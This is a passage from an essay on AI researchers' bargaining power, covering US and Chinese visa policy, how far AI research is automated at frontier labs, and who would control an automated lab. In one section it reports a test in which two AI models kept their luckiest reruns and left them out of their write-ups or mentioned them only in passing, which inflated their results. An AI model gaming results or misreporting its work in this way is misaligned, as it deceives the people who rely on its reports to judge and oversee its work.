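jhallard suggests that officials could use these rules to move researchers between labs. They could renew visas quickly for employees of cooperative companies and slowly for everyone else. They could also require security clearances for certain AI work, then exempt the firms they prefer. Normally only American citizens can get a full clearance, so the requirement would hurt most at labs with many foreign staff.

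No evidence has emerged that the US government has used visa rules to help or punish an AI lab, but it has some of the tools to do so. The secretary of homeland security can exempt individual workers, companies or whole industries from the $100,000 H-1B fee, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Rule Until 2027* (2026). The power to delay employees' visas might persuade a frontier lab to change its policies, though an exemption worth $100,000 wouldn't.

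On 8 October 2026 the US government stopped eight companies from using the labour certification process, the first step towards most employer-sponsored green cards, according to Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026). Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* (2026) reports that Microsoft is one of the eight. Officials cited a federal investigation into employment-based immigration. A Microsoft engineer whose H-1B is running out now has a good reason to look for an employer that can still sponsor a green card. The best researchers are less affected, because people of extraordinary ability can apply for a green card without an employer.

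Rules about layoffs could have a similar effect by accident. Caldwell reports that Trump told officials in September to consider employers' "recent or planned layoffs" when deciding on H-1B petitions. In November the Labor Department proposed tighter limits on green card sponsorship after layoffs, according to Masuda Funai's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026). Large technology companies that cut some jobs while hiring AI researchers could lose foreign staff to fast-growing labs that haven't laid anyone off.

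### China's approach

China has tried to bring researchers home since at least 2008, when its Thousand Talents Plan began offering grants and well-paid posts to scientists abroad. After American investigators began to scrutinise the plan's members, China moved much of this recruitment into less public programmes. Reuters reported in 2023 that one of them, Qiming, offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. In October 2025 China introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign scientists and engineers come without a job offer.

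A 2023 study in *Science* examined the Thousand Talents Plan's branch for younger scientists. The program attracted very good researchers, but the very best were more likely to stay abroad. As in Sweden, resources also mattered. Those who returned later published more as heads of research teams than similar scientists who stayed overseas, mainly because they had more money and larger teams.

Despite these efforts, few of the best Chinese AI researchers have left the United States. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Private companies can be more persuasive than the state. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google in 2025 to lead its AI research, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI.

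China relies more on training people at home. The education ministry approved the first 35 undergraduate degrees in AI in 2019, and within about five years more than 500 universities offered one. Most of these universities won't produce anyone who can advance frontier research, but the best departments clearly do. More than half of DeepSeek's authors with known careers had never worked or studied abroad.

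The Chinese government has also tried to limit AI researchers' travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that they might reveal secrets or that America might detain them to use as bargaining chips. The Information then reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. Neither report shows how many people were affected, and advice to avoid one country is much milder than a ban on leaving.

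Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, is a firmer example. It began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that China had barred two of its co-founders from leaving the country while officials reviewed the sale. The next month the government ordered the companies to undo the deal. Manus built its product largely on other companies' models, so its founders weren't top researchers in the sense used here. But founders who had hoped to escape Chinese control by moving abroad learned that the government could still keep them in the country if they returned.

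### Openness, restriction and leverage

Travel limits weaken a researcher's outside option. In the earlier bargaining example, a rival's offer of $20 million a year gets a researcher $30 million from their own lab. If that rival is abroad and the government blocks the move, the researcher must rely on the best domestic offer. If that offer is $12 million, the researcher gets $26 million. Competition between Chinese companies keeps the drop small, which may be why pay there has risen sharply despite the reported limits. The state gains more than employers do, because neither founders nor researchers can threaten to leave the country.

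In the United States, a researcher on an H-1B or O-1 visa who resigns usually has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. The deadline is easy to meet for someone with an offer from another lab, but it rules out quitting in protest and taking a year off. Visa rules therefore make threats to resign less credible, especially from junior staff, and weaken whatever protection those threats give a lab against the government. Green cards remove the deadline, so delays in granting them preserve the government's leverage.

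But restrictions also affect people who haven't arrived yet. A Chinese researcher in California has less reason to go home if officials might take away their passport, and a student in Toronto has less reason to choose America if their visa depends on the current administration's view of their employer. A more open state has less control over each researcher but attracts more of them. Openness can also lead to more frontier labs at home, which strengthens the government's bargaining position with each lab. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because OpenAI was available the same day. A country with only one frontier lab would have no such alternative, however tightly it controlled the lab's staff.

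The United States experienced the drawbacks of both approaches with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance over alleged communist ties, then kept him in the country for five years so that he couldn't take his knowledge to China. It let him go in 1955, and he led the development of China's first ballistic missiles.

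## How automating AI research changes the dependence on researchers

Labs and governments compete for researchers assuming that people will keep doing the research. AI systems already do a large part of it at frontier labs, so how much a lab will need its researchers depends on which parts are left for them.

### What AI systems do inside labs

Outsiders know about this automation mainly from what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls these releases "patchy". Anthropic has given some of the most detailed figures. In a securities filing in October 2026, it reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

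Some months earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May, and that the typical engineer produced eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic gets the first figure by tracing each line to its source. This method misses some of Claude's lines, and ordinary software generated some of the rest, so people wrote less than 20%. The second figure is much weaker evidence. Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and the same must be true of the figure of 45 times.

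In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tried to measure research as well as code. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses Epoch AI's scale, which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

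Anthropic placed work on this scale by having its own models rate internal records, such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate work AI produced is risky. The word "leads" can also be misunderstood. If a researcher tells Claude to find out why a training run is slow and Claude does the rest, Claude has led the task, but the researcher decided it was worth doing.

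A third measure comes closer to research taste. Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

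These were moments when the researcher was already known to have chosen badly. In a footnote, Anthropic reports the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. Together, these results imply that Mythos Preview would win more than half the time overall only if at least about two-thirds of a researcher's steps were poor. The improvement from 51% to 64% is still evidence that the models are getting better at this. But the comparison is with Anthropic's researchers in general, and the best of them presumably go wrong less often.

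### The effect on the pace of progress

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI assistance was making Anthropic's models improve faster, using benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if METR includes other labs' models.

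Staff reported far larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but the two figures needn't conflict. Redwood Research guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that research labour would have to become about five times faster to double overall progress, because other inputs also limit it. The formula for research effort gives a similar answer. With equal weights for labour and compute and an elasticity of 0.61, twelve times as much labour raises research effort only 2.2 times.

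Anthropic also gave METR data on "attribution of progress to specific staff", according to a METR list that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Such data would be better evidence than pay, citations or share prices of how few people produce most of a lab's gains. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

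For now, AI speeds up AI research mainly by assisting people. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Tests of independent invention

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could make such a contribution without help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method.

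On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when results were compared after similar amounts of time. Most of the gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5 reached 2%, effectively no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its reruns entirely. A lab that relied on such reports would need a skilled person to check each one, which would use up some of the time the agents save.

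One result suggests that a lack of ideas was only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out later and showed signs of having memorised the paper, but they still failed to match it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the human method and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

The test makes the models look worse because Epoch AI compared them with an invention it chose because it had worked. Most human researchers given the same 3,000 hours would probably not have invented anything as good either. The models fell well short of a successful team, which is the relevant standard for replacing top researchers, but the test covers only one invention and doesn't show how they compare with an average team.

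In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The papers' authors wrote down the questions, then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

The agents' logs show where the research went wrong. The agents proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach. Many of the faults that the experts later found had already appeared in the agents' own automated reviews, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else. They stopped after spending less than half of their budget for using AI models.

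Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a tiny sample and that the reviewers, who knew an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach. They also acknowledge that some of their team are known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress. A reader added that the study tested both the models and the software that organised the agents' work, so better software might have improved the results.

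Newer models have come out since both studies. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The results suggest that the newest models still need supervision on ordinary research tasks, though the tasks didn't test invention.

### Why AI can do most of the work and invent little

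AI does best where it can check its own progress. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model while still passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. The speed of each attempt can be measured, so a model can keep a change if it helps and then try another. An open-ended project has no such measure until late, so in the meantime somebody has to judge whether a disappointing result comes from a bad idea or a bad test.

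AI agents have done well on a research problem after people chose it and decided how to score the results. Anthropic had a group of them study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

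Small errors also add up when nobody corrects them. If a project takes 20 decisions in a row and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it has only a 12% chance of finishing without a mistake. If a researcher catches and corrects two out of three mistakes, the chance of finishing with none left uncorrected is 51%. The same agent can therefore be very productive with a good supervisor but produce little of value alone.

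This also limits how much faster a lab can go. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

*Overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]*

Here p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster it becomes. If AI makes 90% of the work 100 times faster, the whole job goes about nine times faster, and the 10% that people still do takes up 92% of the new total time. If AI can speed up only half of the work, the job goes at most twice as fast, however good the AI is at that half. Anthropic has already run into this limit with code, because people can't review it as quickly as Claude writes it.

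Anthropic argues that the work left to people may matter less than it seems, because new ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart. It says most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the measured efficiency gain up to 2023 to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, so rare ideas can produce much of the progress even if they are a small part of the work. Their estimate leaves out improvements in data and engineering, so Anthropic may be right about the typical year. A lab could advance quickly for several years with automated research and still need people for the next big change, or need to copy it from a lab that has them.

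### Two predictions about top researchers

Epoch AI expects the best researchers to become more valuable as research turns into managing "an army of Claudes". It argues that people with deep intuition and experience of running research will get more done, and that even $100 million a year might not be enough to hire them.

In its ten-experiment example, the superstar finds three insights and a very good colleague finds two. If agents do the practical work and each person can direct 100 experiments, the superstar finds 30 and the colleague 20, so the difference grows from one to ten. This requires enough computing power for 100 experiments. If the lab can still run only ten, the difference stays at one.

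Automating AI research would also reduce the number of top researchers a lab needs. If one researcher can direct experiments that used to take ten, the best of the ten may be paid more while the other nine lose their jobs, or at least their influence. A few dozen researchers would benefit, but the rest of the few hundred who now count as top researchers might be worse off.

Alternatively, AI could acquire research taste too. Anthropic suggests that taste may be one more skill that AI lacks for a time and then learns, as it learned to explain jokes. A lab could then run as many copies of an excellent research director as its chips allowed, and it would have no reason to pay a person $30 million a year for judgement it could get from a model for $1 million. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, said in May 2026 that there was an over 60%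 chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

Both predictions could come true, one after the other. Suppose models learn to find two and a half insights in every ten experiments. They now do better than the very good researcher, and the superstar's lead has shrunk from one insight per ten experiments to half of one. But if the lab now runs 100 experiments instead of ten, the superstar adds five insights, five times as many as before automation. Once the models find three in ten, the superstar adds none. Pay for superstars could therefore keep rising until shortly before it collapsed, so a record offer in 2027 would be poor evidence that judgement will stay scarce.

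Other signs would distinguish the two cases better:

| | If judgement stays scarce | If AI acquires research taste |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | the gap between the best and the rest keeps widening | the gap closes once models match the best |
| Hiring | labs compete for research leaders and want fewer people to carry out their ideas | labs hire few researchers, but still want people to check the models' work |
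| Team size | small teams direct many agents | a handful of people oversee the whole lab |
| When a star leaves | the star's projects stall | little changes |

So far, automation hasn't made Anthropic smaller. Its headcount grew more than fivefold in the 21 months to September 2026, while Claude took over most of its coding. In August the company had about 30,000 agents running at once, nearly six per employee. The number of researchers per project would be a better test than headcount. Anthropic says its staff now come up with far more ideas than it can pursue, which fits the first prediction better, since somebody has to choose among them.

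### Who controls an automated lab

In jhallard's scenario, researchers resist a government by working fewer late nights or resigning. AI agents wouldn't do either, so this protection weakens as they take over the research.

In the earlier example, a government that forced a lab to drop its restrictions risked turning a model worth 80 into one worth 50, because the best people might leave. If automation means the model would be worth 85 without them, the government gains even if everyone leaves. But it would still depend on the models, and a model trained to refuse certain military tasks might also refuse to help remove that training.

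Investors and directors would gain in the same way. OpenAI's board gave in to the company's staff in 2023 because nearly all of them would otherwise have left. The board of an automated lab could dismiss the chief executive and continue the same research even if the staff left.

Automation would also make it easier for a lab to keep its knowledge. When researchers resign, they take with them what they remember about which experiments failed, while an agent's work leaves a record on the company's computers. Rivals would find it harder to learn a lab's methods by hiring its staff. But a government could seize those records along with the chips, or a spy could copy them, and a researcher's judgement is much harder to seize or copy.

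Resignations can still matter because of what the public learns from them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 helped drive a surge of public anxiety about AI. Within days, several AI company leaders, including Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, urged a slower pace. The effect of the resignation depended little on whether Anthropic missed Coxon's work. Employees keep this power under automation as long as some of them know what the lab is doing, but a lab with 15 insiders has far fewer potential critics than one with thousands.

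A lab whose staff can't veto its decisions could instead gain bargaining power against everyone. Its executives could make a promise to a government and be sure of keeping it, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made harder. They could also refuse a government's demands without worrying that staff would leave over the lost business. Fifteen people who agree can hold out more easily than 200 who don't. And if automated research let the lab pull ahead, its customers would have worse alternatives. For example, if the lab's model is worth 100 to a government and the value of the best rival model falls from 90 to 40, the amount the lab and the government are bargaining over rises from 10 to 60.

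This argument is convincing for customers and most investors, who can only accept the lab's terms or go elsewhere, but much less so for the lab's own government, which can use force. The larger the lab's lead, the more a government stands to gain by taking control, and once research is automated, staff can no longer make the lab less valuable to the government by leaving. The lab would have to rely on the courts, as Anthropic mostly did in 2026.

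Suppliers of computing power are another exception. If the supply of chips limited the pace of research, a lab's executives would depend less on researchers and more on companies such as Amazon and Google. Those companies can raise prices or serve a rival first, though they can't walk out in protest as researchers can.

### A closing window

Axios reports that some researchers see less and less time left to command a premium for their expertise, because AI may eventually do more of the work of improving models. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to wealthy technology workers, said that even engineers with a lot of stock often ask what would happen if their good fortune changed.

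This gives researchers a reason to ask for money sooner. A four-year stock award that begins in December 2026 will be only half vested by the end of 2028, the date in Clark's forecast. A researcher who takes that forecast seriously should prefer cash now, or shares that vest faster, to a larger award that depends on the lab still wanting to employ them in 2030.

Individual researchers also have a reason to help end labs' dependence on them. Labs will pay well for work on AI that improves AI, as in Lilian Weng's reported new job at OpenAI, because each lab wants to automate research first. A researcher who turns down such a job loses the pay, and somebody else probably does the work. Only a large group could change the outcome, and some have tried. According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies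 signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international efforts to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development.

For now, automation may be strengthening researchers' threats to walk out. Each researcher who directs dozens of agents and checks their results is responsible for more of the lab's output than before, so a walkout would leave more work without competent supervision. Researchers who want lasting influence would do better to use this period to obtain protections that would remain even if labs stopped needing them, such as votes, board seats or laws.
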